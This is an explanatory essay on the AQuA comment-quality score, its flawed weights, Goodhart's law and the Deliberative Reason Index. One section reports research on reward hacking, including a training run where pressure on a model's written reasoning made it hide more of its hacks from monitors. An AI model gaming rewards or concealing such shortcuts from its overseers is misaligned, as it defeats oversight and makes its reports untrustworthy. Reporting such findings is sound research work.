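| Is relevant to the topic | +0.209 | +0.471 |
| Tells a personal story | +0.106 | +0.239 |
| Discriminates | +0.029 | +0.066 |
| Expresses respect or thanks | +0.007 | +0.017 |
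| Refers to the content of other comments | −0.028 | −0.064 |
| Refers to other users | −0.038 | −0.085 |
| Insults someone | −0.059 | −0.133 |
| Asks a genuine question | −0.073 | −0.165 |
| Is sarcastic | −0.152 | −0.342 |

A genuine question costs more than an insult, and both ways of responding to others cost something too.

### Scoring a few comments

Behrendt and colleagues applied AQuA to the Europolis transcripts after translating them into German. The contribution with the lowest score was a question to another participant, Udo, about how far the problem of labour migration was growing. The adapters found three features in it, all at level 3: a genuine question, a reference to another user and a reference to the content of other comments. The calculation is short:

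s = 3 × (−0.0733 − 0.0377 − 0.0285) = −0.418

AQuA = 5 × (−0.418 + 1.669) ÷ 6.659 = 0.94

This matches the published score of 0.9393. A comment in which the adapters found no features would have s = 0 and score 1.25, so the question to Udo scored lower than an empty comment would. Behrendt and colleagues don't mention the 1.25 figure, but it follows from the formula.

The next two lowest-scoring contributions also fall below 1.25. In one, somebody thanks the last speaker and calls on Aurore, who had wanted to speak before the break. It scored 0.98, partly because an adapter detected a trace of sarcasm. In the other, which scored 1.00, a participant admits to not knowing what the group is discussing and asks whether it is quotas. Behrendt and colleagues observe that all three are clarifying questions and describe low-scoring comments as adding little to the discussion. But inviting quiet participants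 to speak is a large part of good moderation, and a person who doesn't know the topic can hardly weigh anyone's reasons.

To see how the weights affect scores in a local discussion, suppose the adapters rate the Mill Street comments as a careful coder might. The long comment is relevant, states facts and an opinion, justifies its claims and proposes a barrier. With each of these at level 3, it scores 3.43. Dana's story about the missed dialysis sessions scores 2.38 for relevance, facts and storytelling. The question to Dana scores 1.41 because its relevance only just makes up for the deductions.

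Suppose the author of the long comment reads Dana's objection and adds the line, "Dana, would it help if the barrier opened for the minibus?" The comment already has the top level for proposing a solution, so the new idea doesn't raise the score. The line also adds a question, a reference to a user and a reference to what she wrote, which together lower the score from 3.43 to 3.12. If the author had insulted Dana instead, the score would have dropped only to 3.30.

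All of this assumes that the other predictions stay the same, which a real program does not guarantee, but the direction is clear. To reach a perfect 5, a comment needs level 3 on every feature with a positive weight and 0 on every feature with a negative one. Such a comment would propose a solution, justify it and tell a personal story, but it would also refer to another user's personal characteristics and discriminate against somebody. It would ask no questions and respond to nobody. It would be hard to write, because it would have to bring up another user's characteristics without referring to that user.

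### One comment among 178

Behrendt and colleagues call the large positive weight for personal references surprising, since the literature values engagement with people's positions rather than their traits. Their table of label counts explains the weight. Only 178 of the comments with a crowd verdict had a rating for this feature, which was 0 in 177 of them and 1 in the other.

The weight therefore depends on what the crowd thought of a single comment. When only one comment out of n has a feature, and the crowd called that comment and m − 1 others enriching, the correlation simplifies to:

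r = √[(n − m) ÷ ((n − 1) × m)]

The paper does not give m for these 178 comments, but m = 20 gives √(158 ÷ 3,540) = 0.2113, the published weight. If the crowd had rejected that one comment, the weight would have been about −0.03. References to the tone, spelling or format of other comments have a similar weight, −0.027, and also occurred in a single comment. The formula for a rejected comment gives exactly this weight, again with 20 enriching comments out of 178.

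The weight for discrimination is nearly as fragile. Coders found discrimination in eight of the 178 comments, and the weight can be reproduced only if the crowd called one or two of them enriching. If it had called none of them enriching, the weight would have been about −0.07. One of the three top-scoring Europolis contributions got an extra 0.066 points from this feature. Its speaker had argued for giving persecuted people asylum and letting them work, so the adapter seems to have detected discrimination where there was none, and the error raised the score because the weight has the wrong sign.

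Five features have only 178 labels, while the other fifteen have 1,740, probably because the coders of #meinfernsehen2021 did not rate the five. *Der Einsatz von Moderation bei #meinfernsehen2021*, Heinbach and Wilms's study of how moderators worked on that platform, lists the features it used, and the same five are missing. If the coders did skip them, about 1,560 of the 1,740 comments behind the remaining weights come from one website, where the organisers had asked for views on the future of public television. Nearly half of the 1,740 comments contained at least a hint of a proposal. Proposals may matter less to people reading comments under a news story, but AQuA gives them the same weight, 0.395, on every platform.

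### Why a correlation is a poor price for a question

Two of the researchers behind AQuA count questions and replies as good signs in other work. Dominique Heinbach's entry in a database of coding schemes (Heinbach, 2022) lists genuine questions among the measures of rationality. The companion entry, *Interactivity/Reciprocity* (Heinbach, 2022), measures reciprocity by references to other users and to the content of their comments, and describes reciprocity as essential to the benefits of deliberation. In their study of moderators, Heinbach and Wilms averaged questions into an index of rationality and both kinds of reference into an index of reciprocity, all with a positive sign.

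The negative signs in AQuA come from the crowd's verdicts, but they do not show that the crowd disliked questions. A correlation compares comments that have a feature with comments that don't, and these comments differ in other ways as well. People who ask something often write a line or two and propose nothing. Here is an invented set of 200 comments in which the crowd likes both questions and proposals:

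| | With a question | Without a question |
|---|---|---|
| With a proposal | 9 of 10 enriching (90%) | 72 of 90 enriching (80%) |
| Without a proposal | 12 of 60 enriching (20%) | 4 of 40 enriching (10%) |
| All comments | 21 of 70 enriching (30%) | 76 of 130 enriching (58%) |

Whether or not a comment contains a proposal, a question raises its chance of being called enriching by ten percentage points. Yet the correlation between asking a question and being called enriching is −0.27, because most questions are in comments without a proposal, which are called enriching less often. A score that used this correlation as a weight would penalise an author for adding a question that the crowd would have welcomed.

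A multiple regression would help, since it estimates each feature's contribution while holding the others constant. Behrendt and colleagues don't report one, so the paper doesn't show whether the invented pattern resembles the real one. The crowd may actually have disliked questions.

There is a reasonable case for correlation weights when the aim is prediction. *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions* (Dana and Dawes, 2004) compared them with regression in a long series of tests and recommended simple weights for most problems that social scientists face. How widely that advice holds is still in dispute. The comparisons tested how well a whole set of weights predicts an outcome in cases like those already seen. A set can do this well even if some of its weights have the wrong sign, as long as the features keep occurring together in the same way.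 But an author who revises a comment to raise its score changes one feature and leaves the rest alone, which changes how the features occur together.

Correlations also shrink when a feature is rare, even if it has a strong effect where it occurs. Coders found some degree of insult in only 70 of the 1,740 comments, against 150 with a genuine question and 808 with a proposal. The published counts let us correct for this by measuring how much the share of favourable verdicts changes with each step on the coders' scale. By that measure, a step of insult matters about 36 percent as much as a step of solution proposal, whereas AQuA gives it only 15 percent as much weight. AQuA penalises questions more than insults because insults were so rare in this sample, and the correction reverses that order.

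Some of the weights are also too small to distinguish from chance. With 1,740 comments, chance alone will produce a correlation beyond 0.047 in either direction about one time in twenty. The weights for referring to users (−0.038), referring to the content of their comments (−0.028) and respect (+0.007) all fall inside that range. The crowd's judgments had no clear relation to whether a comment responded to anybody. AQuA still lowers a comment's score slightly for replying to others, though the theory behind the features implies that replying should raise it.

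### How well the score has held up

Behrendt and colleagues tested the adapters on 2,614 Facebook comments that they had kept out of training. The average weighted F1 was 0.78, but this figure is inflated by features that are nearly always absent.

Relevance had the lowest F1, at 0.37 to 0.39 depending on the version of BERT. The published code gives the adapters only the text of the comment, so they score relevance without the topic. Errors in relevance can change the total a lot, because it is worth up to 0.471 points. For example, the adapter scored the question to Udo zero for relevance, although both the question and the discussion were about migration. With full marks for relevance, the question would have scored 1.41 instead of 0.94. Sarcasm, which has the largest negative weight, had an F1 of about 0.48.

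To test AQuA on unfamiliar text, the researchers translated Kolhatkar and Taboada's 1,121 test comments from SOCC into German and used AQuA to predict which ones the crowd had called constructive. It reached an F1 of 0.82 when comments scoring 2.3 or more counted as constructive. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this threshold because it worked best on these same comments. That probably inflated the result only slightly, since they adjusted only one number, and the result is still good for a score built on German Facebook posts and applied to translated Canadian comments. But Kolhatkar and Taboada had reached 0.79 on the SOCC comments with a classifier that used only comment length.

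A second SOCC test is less convincing than its scores make it seem. The researchers compared single adapters' predictions with the crowd's toxicity ratings. Adapters such as vulgarity, sarcasm and insult had F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.70, which the researchers reported as a good result. The insult adapter did best of these, with 0.704. But 829 of the 1,043 comments rated for toxicity were not toxic at all, so a program that called every comment harmless would also get a weighted F1 of 0.704. The other incivility adapters did worse than that program.

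Behrendt and colleagues plotted the scores of the Europolis contributions against their word counts. The shortest contributions scored lowest, but the highest scores went to contributions of medium length, not the longest. The researchers conclude that length alone does not drive the score. The plot supports this, since a score that measured only length would keep rising with word count. But scores do rise with length among the shorter contributions, and the plot does not show how much of that rise is due to length itself. This matters for online comments because most of them are short.

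### Who should set the weights

Behrendt and colleagues give two reasons for building the score this way. First, they doubt that all the dimensions of deliberative quality matter equally, as earlier research had assumed by averaging them. Second, if some dimensions should count for more, they would rather take the weights from people who might read and write such comments than choose the weights themselves. The crowd workers came from a range of social and educational backgrounds, so the weights do not simply reflect the taste of a few academics.

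The larger weights support this reasonably well. Proposals, justifications and relevance all have clear positive correlations across 1,740 comments, and a reader who wants the council to hear workable ideas about Mill Street would probably agree that they matter. For personal references and discrimination, though, only a handful of judgments show what readers think. The crowd also judged whole comments and was never asked how much a question or a reply adds.

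Behrendt and colleagues also argue that AQuA is transparent. It keeps the twenty predictions next to the total, so an editor can see that a comment scored low for asking a question and not for insulting anyone. The code is online, and anyone can change the weights. They also published the formula and the counts, which made it possible to find every fault in the weights described here. If a language-model judge returned only a 2 for the question to Dana, an editor would have much less to examine.

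Changing the weights can reverse the order of two comments, even when their text and the adapters' predictions stay the same. Suppose an editor gives asking a question, referring to a user and referring to the content of a comment the same weight as a justification, 0.290. After rescaling to the new range, the question to Dana scores 2.54 and the long comment, which had scored higher, scores 2.34. Crowd data cannot determine which order is right, because that depends on what the editor wants the discussion for.

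Changing the weights also doesn't change the adapters. A reply that misquotes Dana and one that finds a way to get her father to the clinic could both get a 3 for referring to the content of her comment.

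## Why a score can fail once comments are chosen by it or written for it

When a site highlights its highest-scoring comments, both selection and incentives can make the score less reliable. Selection affects existing comments, because the site picks some that are good and others that the program overrated. This happens from the first day, even if no commenter knows that a score exists. Incentives affect future comments, because people who want to be highlighted may write to suit the program. They can do this only if they notice what gets highlighted and have some idea how to get their own comments chosen. Tests of agreement with coders reveal little about either effect, since they average over whole samples of comments that nobody wrote for a program.

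### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that, in the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by setting targets for quantities that had a stable relationship with it. In most cases the relationship broke down once the banks had set the target. Goodhart concluded that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it to control events.

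Most people know Goodhart's law in the later wording of anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is catchier but more sweeping, because it drops Goodhart's "tend to". Neither version specifies how much pressure it takes to make a measure fail, or how bad the result will be.

Comment sections have regularities of the same kind, such as the link between a comment's length and how well it is argued. That link may not hold once people add words to get their comments highlighted.

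### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can occur in a comment section.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a score reflects partly the value of a comment and partly noise, so the comments at the top tend to be both good and overrated. If a program slightly overrates any comment that mentions children, the long comment about Mill Street will score a little too high, and a site that picks only the best of every hundred comments will pick many whose scores are inflated by errors like this. On average, the comments it picks will be worse than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

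Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds among ordinary comments breaks down among unusual ones. A 5,000-word comment would not necessarily be better than a shorter one, even though constructive comments were longer than the others in Kolhatkar and Taboada's test data. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation, which is estimating within the observed range, and extrapolation, which is guessing beyond it. AQuA's highest possible score, which requires a comment to discriminate against somebody, lies far outside the observed range.

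In causal Goodhart, the people in charge act on something that accompanies quality without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the case where informative answers are both longer and better, so selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. A newspaper would make this mistake if it required every comment to have at least 60 words. A bus driver who knows that the number 14 can't turn at the north end of Mill Street would have to pad the comment or not post it.

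Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. Suppose a shopkeepers' association wants the barrier and polishes only the comments that support it. The highlighted comments will then lean towards the barrier, even if the other side has equally good reasons. A site can also create the motive, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people started breeding cobras. In a comment section, someone might add a second reason they don't believe because comments with two reasons rank higher.

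Manheim and Garrabrant link the adversarial variant to Campbell's law, which holds that relying heavily on an indicator also distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. In a comment section, relying heavily on the score may therefore make the discussion worse, as well as making the score less accurate.

### Picking three comments out of a hundred

How much harm selection does depends mainly on the noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the simplest model:

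score = value + noise

Suppose that both value and noise follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), that noise is independent of value, and that an average comment has a value of 0. The correlation between score and value is then

correlation = 1 ÷ √(1 + e²)

where e is the spread of the noise divided by the spread of the value. If the two spreads are equal, e is 1 and the correlation is 0.71.

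An editor now highlights 3 comments out of 100. If the editor could see value directly, the best three would average 2.20 standard deviations above the mean. The editor sees only scores, which vary more than value does, and the three highest average 3.11. Half of that is value and half is noise, so the highlighted comments have an average value of 1.56. Picking at random would average 0, so the editor gets 71 percent of the possible gain. Even if the noise had twice the spread of the value, the top three would still average 0.98.

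Stricter selection also helps in this model. The top 3 of 10,000 comments would have an average value of about 2.6. But the score gets worse at ranking the comments within the chosen group. Among the top 3 percent, the correlation between score and value is only 0.33, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that it approaches zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this pattern "benign" in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. The score now hardly distinguishes between very good comments, but the value of the top comments keeps rising. This would be a failure by Strathern's wording, but the editor has no reason to stop using the score.

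*Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat, because we can use Bayes's rule to calculate how far to discount a high score. In the example, the discount is one half for every comment, which corrects the editor's expectations but doesn't change how the comments rank. The ranking can change if some scores are noisier than others. If one comment scores 3 with noise that has the same spread as the value, and another scores 2.5 with noise that has half that spread, the best estimates of their values are 1.5 and 2.0, so the editor should prefer the comment with the lower score.

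### When some errors are very large

If errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are almost impossible. An error above four standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than one above two. Other kinds of noise have a heavier tail, meaning that large errors are less rare. Under a power law, doubling the size of an error always makes it rarer by the same factor, such as eight.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the noise in a score follows a power law with a heavier tail than the value it is meant to measure, score and value become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring items.

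To see why, suppose a comment needs a score of 10 to be highlighted. A worthless comment, with a value of 0, needs at least 10 points of noise, while a good comment, with a value of 1, needs at least 9. Under the power law with the factor of eight, noise that exceeds a minimum does so by half that minimum on average. Highlighted worthless comments therefore average 10 + 5 = 15 points, and highlighted good ones average 10 + 4.5 = 14.5. Good comments are still more likely to be highlighted, but among highlighted comments, a higher score is evidence of a worse comment.

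In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, value lies between 0 and 1, and the noise follows a power law with only 1/256 the spread of the value, so the overall correlation between score and value is greater than 0.9999. Yet as selection gets stricter, the average value of the chosen items first rises and then falls sharply, until it is no better than picking at random. Near-perfect agreement across a whole test set therefore doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked items are any good.

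The size of the danger varies a lot, however. In another of their examples, both value and noise follow power laws and the noise has the heavier tail, but the reversal begins only around the top 1 in 4 million comments. Four million is about six times the number of comments that *The Globe and Mail*'s opinion pages collected in the five years covered by SOCC. If the value has the heavier tail, the score gets better towards the top, and its correlation with the value approaches 1.

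By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, selecting less than the top 49 percent may do harm when the correlation is 0.9, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. This caution makes sense when the noise has a heavy tail, but it is far too strict when the noise is normally distributed, since the editor in the earlier example did well selecting the top 3 percent with a correlation of 0.71.

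No real comment score follows a power law exactly, because the scales have a maximum, such as 5 for AQuA, but rare gross errors can have much the same effect. For example, a program might score 10,000 comments, spread evenly over 100 threads, and give full marks to 10 that just repeat one sentence. If the site highlights three comments per thread, at most 10 of the 300 highlighted comments are worthless, or about 3 percent. If it publishes the ten highest-scoring comments of the month and no other comment got full marks, all ten are worthless. A random test set of 1,000 comments would contain about one of these worthless comments, which would barely affect the F1 score.

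So far the noise has been independent of the value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case where the noise depends on the value and has the heaviest tail for the worst items. Stricter selection then lowers the value of the selected items without limit, even though the noise averages zero at every level of value.

Majka and El-Mhamdi give a similar example in which value gets ever closer to zero but can't fall below it. Oddly, it falls faster when the tail of the noise is lighter. Doubling the score required for selection cuts the expected value to a quarter with one tail, and to a sixteenth with a lighter one. How far value falls therefore depends on which comments the program overrates as well as on the weight of the tail.

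People who write for the score can create this kind of dependence, because a comment written only to impress the program has little value and a lot of noise that raises its score.

### Writing for the score

A marker is anything that raises a comment's score without improving the comment. Extra length can be a marker, and so can a "because" with no real reason behind it. How much damage markers do depends on how much time and effort writers spend adding them, and in particular on whether this takes time away from reasoning.

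Suppose first that they don't. A writer can put v points of reasoning into a comment at a cost of v², and m points of markers at a cost of m²/4. The score is v + m, and each point of score is worth 1 to the writer, who therefore wants to make this as large as possible:

v + m − v² − m²/4

The writer adds reasoning until the effort of adding a little more equals the reward for it, which happens when 2v = 1, so v = 0.5. For markers, the condition is m/2 = 1, so m = 2.

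Somebody who would otherwise have written nothing now contributes half a point of reasoning, but the comment scores 2.5 because markers account for the other two points. A site that looked only at scores would overestimate the improvement by a factor of five. Doubling the reward doubles both the reasoning and the markers, so the proportion stays the same. If each point of markers takes away more than a quarter of a point of value for readers, they are worse off despite the better reasoning.

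Adding markers takes much less effort with a language model. If that effort fell to a tenth, to m²/40, the same writer would choose m = 20, and markers would make up 98 percent of the score. Language models could offset some of this by making reasoning easier too.

In a second version of the example, the writer has one hour. An hour of reasoning raises the score by 1 point, and an hour of adding markers raises it by 3. Before the site introduced highlighting, the writer cared about Mill Street and spent the whole hour on reasoning, so the value and the score were both 1. A writer who now cares only about the score spends the whole hour on markers, which raises the score to 3 and reduces the value to zero.

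In the first version, the writer makes an extra effort to add the markers, so they don't take time away from reasoning. In the second, the writer's time is fixed, so adding markers leaves less of it for reasoning. Real commenters are probably somewhere in between, because few have a strict time limit but most have limited patience.

Thomas and Uminsky describe a case from England's health service that resembles the second version. Hospitals had targets for emergency department waiting times. Some cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency department, and some kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances. Official figures showed that 90 percent of patients were seen in less than four hours, but only 69 percent of patients surveyed said they had been.

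Their example of essay grading is closer to comment scoring. Software in at least 22 US states graded essays mainly on measures such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. Computer-generated gibberish with plenty of sophisticated words got good grades. Essays by students from mainland China also got higher grades from the software than from expert graders, possibly because the students used memorised passages. If so, some students had worked out what earned high grades without seeing the software's formula. They had more reason to try than most commenters do, because a grade can affect someone's future and a highlighted comment rarely does.

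A writer's own motives can counter this pressure. In the one-hour example, suppose the writer also gets satisfaction worth w from each point of genuine reasoning. An hour of reasoning is then worth 1 + w and an hour of markers is worth 3, so the writer chooses reasoning if w is greater than 2.

In *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, Braganza (2019) simulates people who compete on an imperfect measure but also care to some extent about the goal behind it. The simulation suggests that corruption in such a competition settles at a level that depends on how much information the measure contains about the goal and how strongly people care about the goal for its own sake.

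Braganza defines that information by asking whether the goal would still benefit if everybody worked only towards the measure. With AQuA, it might if the goal is to collect proposals for a town council, because proposals and justifications have the largest weights. It probably would not if the goal is for Dana to get a fair hearing.

In the simulation, people made the most effort when competition was moderate. Highlighting 3 of 100 comments is intense competition by Braganza's measure, since 97 percent lose. But losers in the simulation risk being forced out of their profession, while a commenter who isn't highlighted loses very little. The pressure on most commenters should therefore be weaker than in the science and business careers Braganza has in mind. Campaigners and people who comment to promote themselves may be exceptions.

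Computer scientists call such situations strategic classification, after a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. In their model, the designer first chooses a classifier, and people then change their features if a better label is worth the effort. The changes don't make anyone more deserving of the label, so the designer tries to choose a classifier that still works after people adapt. Suppose every commenter can add enough markers to gain 2 points. The site could raise its threshold by 2 points and highlight the same people as before, but an honest writer who refuses to add markers would then miss out.

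Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan allow for effort that produces real improvement. They ask when a scoring rule can get people to direct their effort as the designer wants, if the rule depends only on visible features and never lowers a score when a feature improves. Roughly, such a rule exists only if people can't produce features that are at least as good with less effort. The example with the hour doesn't meet this condition, because 20 minutes of markers produce the same point as an hour of reasoning. Changing the weights can't fix that while the program uses only the same features. It would need a feature that reasoning improves and markers don't, such as Dana's own judgement of whether a comment answered her objection.

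### The same problem in training AI

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving its actions a numerical reward, so that behaviour with a high reward becomes more common. The reward is usually a proxy for what the developers want. This makes reinforcement learning convenient for studying Goodhart's law, because researchers can define a true reward, train the program on a different one and measure both.

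Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, paired true rewards with proxies in small artificial worlds, such as grids on which a program moves from square to square. They optimised for each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded what happened to the true reward. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell, an effect they called "common (albeit not universal)".

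In their geometric explanation, the possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and optimisation moves through it in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. At first, this usually increases the true reward too. When the path reaches a face, it must turn and follow that face. The new direction still increases the proxy but may reduce the true reward. A writer with one hour faces a similar limit. Once the hour is full, they can raise the score further only by spending time on markers instead of reasoning.

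A more recent case involves language models, many of which write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this reasoning to look for reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Terms associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training, but the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

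Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent over the same run. If the hacks themselves increased as much, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who counted only mentions of hacking would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run without the pressure on written reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop in mentions, but not that it caused the increase in hacking, which might have happened anyway.

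A score that penalises rudeness puts commenters under similar pressure. Someone who looks down on Dana's objection can leave out the insult and write, "How touching that some people would plan a whole town around one car." The comment is still contemptuous, but a program is less likely to detect the contempt. AQuA, for instance, is poor at recognising sarcasm.

Training adjusts a model repeatedly in response to its rewards, whereas a commenter might post twice a month and never learn the score, so people would probably adapt more slowly and less completely. That changes if the program is public, as AQuA is, because a writer can then score twenty drafts at home and post the best one.

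The amount of cheating can also change. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### Is the law too loose to predict anything?

Goodhart's law can look impossible to refute. If a score fails, that confirms the law, and if it holds up, a defender can always reply that the pressure was too weak. Goodhart's own wording includes "tend to", so it is compatible with almost any outcome.

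This is a fair objection to the slogan, but the models behind it do make predictions, and they differ from case to case:

| Failure is | Under selection | Under incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Value has a heavier tail than the noise | Nobody writes for the score, or better reasoning is the cheapest way to raise it |
| Mild | Errors follow a bell curve and don't depend on value | Markers take extra effort, but no time away from reasoning, and hardly bother readers |
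| Likely | Some poor comments get very high scores, and the site picks only from the very top | Markers are cheaper than reasoning and take time away from it |

An editor can check the predictions about selection before highlighting anything. Coders who can't see the scores would rate comments from each part of the score range, including plenty from the very top, because a random sample would contain too few of those. If the errors are harmless, the coders' ratings will keep rising with the score. If the ratings level off or fall near the top, the site should choose less strictly.

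Testing the predictions about incentives requires data from before and after a site introduces highlighting. If the writer who puts separate effort into reasoning and markers is a good model, coders will find somewhat better reasoning, but scores will have risen much more. If the writer with one hour is the better model, scores will rise while the coders' ratings fall. If ratings and scores rise by similar amounts and stay there, Goodhart's law will have poorly predicted what happened at that site. The outcome can't be predicted from theory alone because it depends on how much effort reasoning and markers take for real commenters and how much those commenters want to be highlighted.

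## Tests with machine-written and altered text: high scores without deliberation

Researchers can test directly whether text produced without deliberation can score well. They create text with the scored features, such as reasons and polite acknowledgements, and use a different measure to check whether the participants deliberated.

### Debates with nobody else in the room

Jang and colleagues placed their simulated Korean citizens in both ordinary debates and what they call sealed monologues, which rule out deliberation by removing the other participants. In the debates, each simulated citizen, or agent, read everything said so far and spoke once in each of three rounds. In the monologues, the same agents also spoke three times, but each saw only its own earlier turns.

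The monologues scored slightly higher than the debates. The two outside judges gave the monologues an average of 2.15 out of 3 for justification, against 1.95 for the debates. On the common good the monologues got 1.43 out of 2 against 1.34, and on respect 1.28 against 1.25. Each judge separately scored the monologues higher on all three measures, which is reassuring because the two often disagreed about single turns.

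An agent can earn marks for respect with no other participants, because the judges' instructions also credit respect for counterarguments, and the agent can raise a counterargument itself and then acknowledge it. The researchers couldn't score the monologues for reciprocity, so a score that gave reciprocity real weight would catch this particular failure.

Reciprocity doesn't show that anyone was influenced, though. It averaged 0.96 out of 1 in debates where no agent changed sides and 0.85 in debates where 47 percent did. People can listen carefully and still keep their opinion. Changing sides is also weak evidence of influence, because in five of the six models tested, the monologue groups ended with nearly the same split of opinion as the debating groups.

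The researchers also gave agents an argument against their own position and varied the label showing who had made it. In every model, fewer agents switched sides when the label named another participant than when there was no label. When the label named the agent itself, 81 to 93 percent switched.

Real people behave differently from simulated ones. During a three-day session of a South Korean citizens' panel on two nuclear reactors in 2017, support for finishing the reactors went from 59.3 to 59.2 percent. In simulated versions of the panel, support shifted by up to 18 points, and all six models ended with a majority against finishing them. The monologue test therefore shows a weakness in the scores but very little about how people deliberate.

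### The Deliberative Reason Index

A better check would not require anyone to change sides or agree. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) developed one for whole groups, called the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI). Before and after a discussion, each participant privately rates some 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and ranks a handful of policy options by preference. The index measures whether participants who agree on the considerations agree to a similar degree on the policy options.

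For each pair of participants, the researchers compute two Spearman correlations, one for considerations and one for preferences. A Spearman correlation is 1 if two people put the items in the same order and −1 if one order reverses the other. The gap between a pair's two correlations shows how badly their considerations and preferences match:

DRI = 1 − 2 × the average gap over all pairs

Suppose Dana and two other residents, Ben and Carla, rank four considerations about Mill Street and four options for it. Discussion changes only Ben's ranking of the considerations.

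| | Dana | Ben before | Ben after | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients must be able to reach the clinic | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Children must be safe at the crossing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The council should keep costs down | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Shops need more passers-by | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| *Option:* leave the street open | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| *Option:* a barrier that opens for the minibus | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
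| *Option:* close the street at weekends only | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| *Option:* close the street completely | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With four items, the correlation is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the squared rank differences. For Dana's and Ben's considerations before the discussion, that sum is 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6, so the correlation is 0.4. Their preferences correlate at −0.4, so the gap is 0.8. They care about similar things but want different outcomes, and their answers don't show why.

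While talking, Ben realises that the shops matter more to him than he had thought, and the clinic less. The correlation between his considerations and Dana's falls to −0.4, the same as for their preferences, so the gap disappears:

| Pair | Considerations, before → after | Preferences | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana and Ben | 0.4 → −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 → 0 |
| Dana and Carla | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
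| Ben and Carla | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 → 0.2 |

The average gap drops from 0.40 to 0.13, and the DRI rises from 0.20 to 0.73. Dana and Ben disagree more than before, but their concerns now explain their preferences. Dana might not call this progress, since Ben now puts the clinic last. The index measures whether a disagreement makes sense, which is only part of what people want from a discussion.

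Niemeyer and colleagues found that the DRI rose in 16 of 19 forums. The most striking rise was in an Australian citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest. Its 12 members largely agreed on considerations at the start but ranked the options very differently, and their DRI went from −0.07, about what random answers would give, to 0.49. In a Swedish study, the DRI rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only filled in the surveys. This supports the DRI as a sign of deliberation, although the researchers acknowledge that the effect of discussion is hard to separate from that of the information participants receive.

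The DRI would make a poor target. If everyone copied one answer sheet, all correlations would be 1 and so would the index. The index can also rise because people leave. In one forum, the firmest climate sceptics left once they realised that their views would not prevail, and Niemeyer and colleagues report better deliberative reason afterwards. Results also depend on the choice of survey statements, and in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, Flechtner (2025) warns that the method lacks standardisation, which makes results from different forums harder to compare.

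### Groups of models that score like people

Maurice Flechtner later used AQuA and the DRI together in *The Deliberative Deficit* to test whether language models that talk like good deliberators also reason together like them. The study used groups of five agents and 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The 11 configurations included mixed groups and models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Some groups only filled in the DRI survey twice. Others discussed the topic in between, with two turns per agent and either a basic prompt or one that spelled out deliberative norms. Five repetitions of each combination gave 1,980 runs, 1,320 of them with discussion.

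| Measure | Groups of models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mean AQuA score | 2.939 | 2.980 |
| Spread of AQuA scores (standard deviation) | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Gain in DRI, detailed prompt | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Average distance between participants' survey answers, before | 6.51 | 18.78 |
| The same, after | 6.77 | 17.57 |

The models scored almost as high on AQuA as the human speakers at Europolis. Their scores also varied much less, but this may be because they were averaged. The paper's table lists 910 single human speeches but 1,320 whole machine discussions of ten turns each, so each machine score may be an average over ten turns. Averaging ten unrelated human speeches in the same way would reduce their spread from 0.43 to about 0.14, close to the models' figure.

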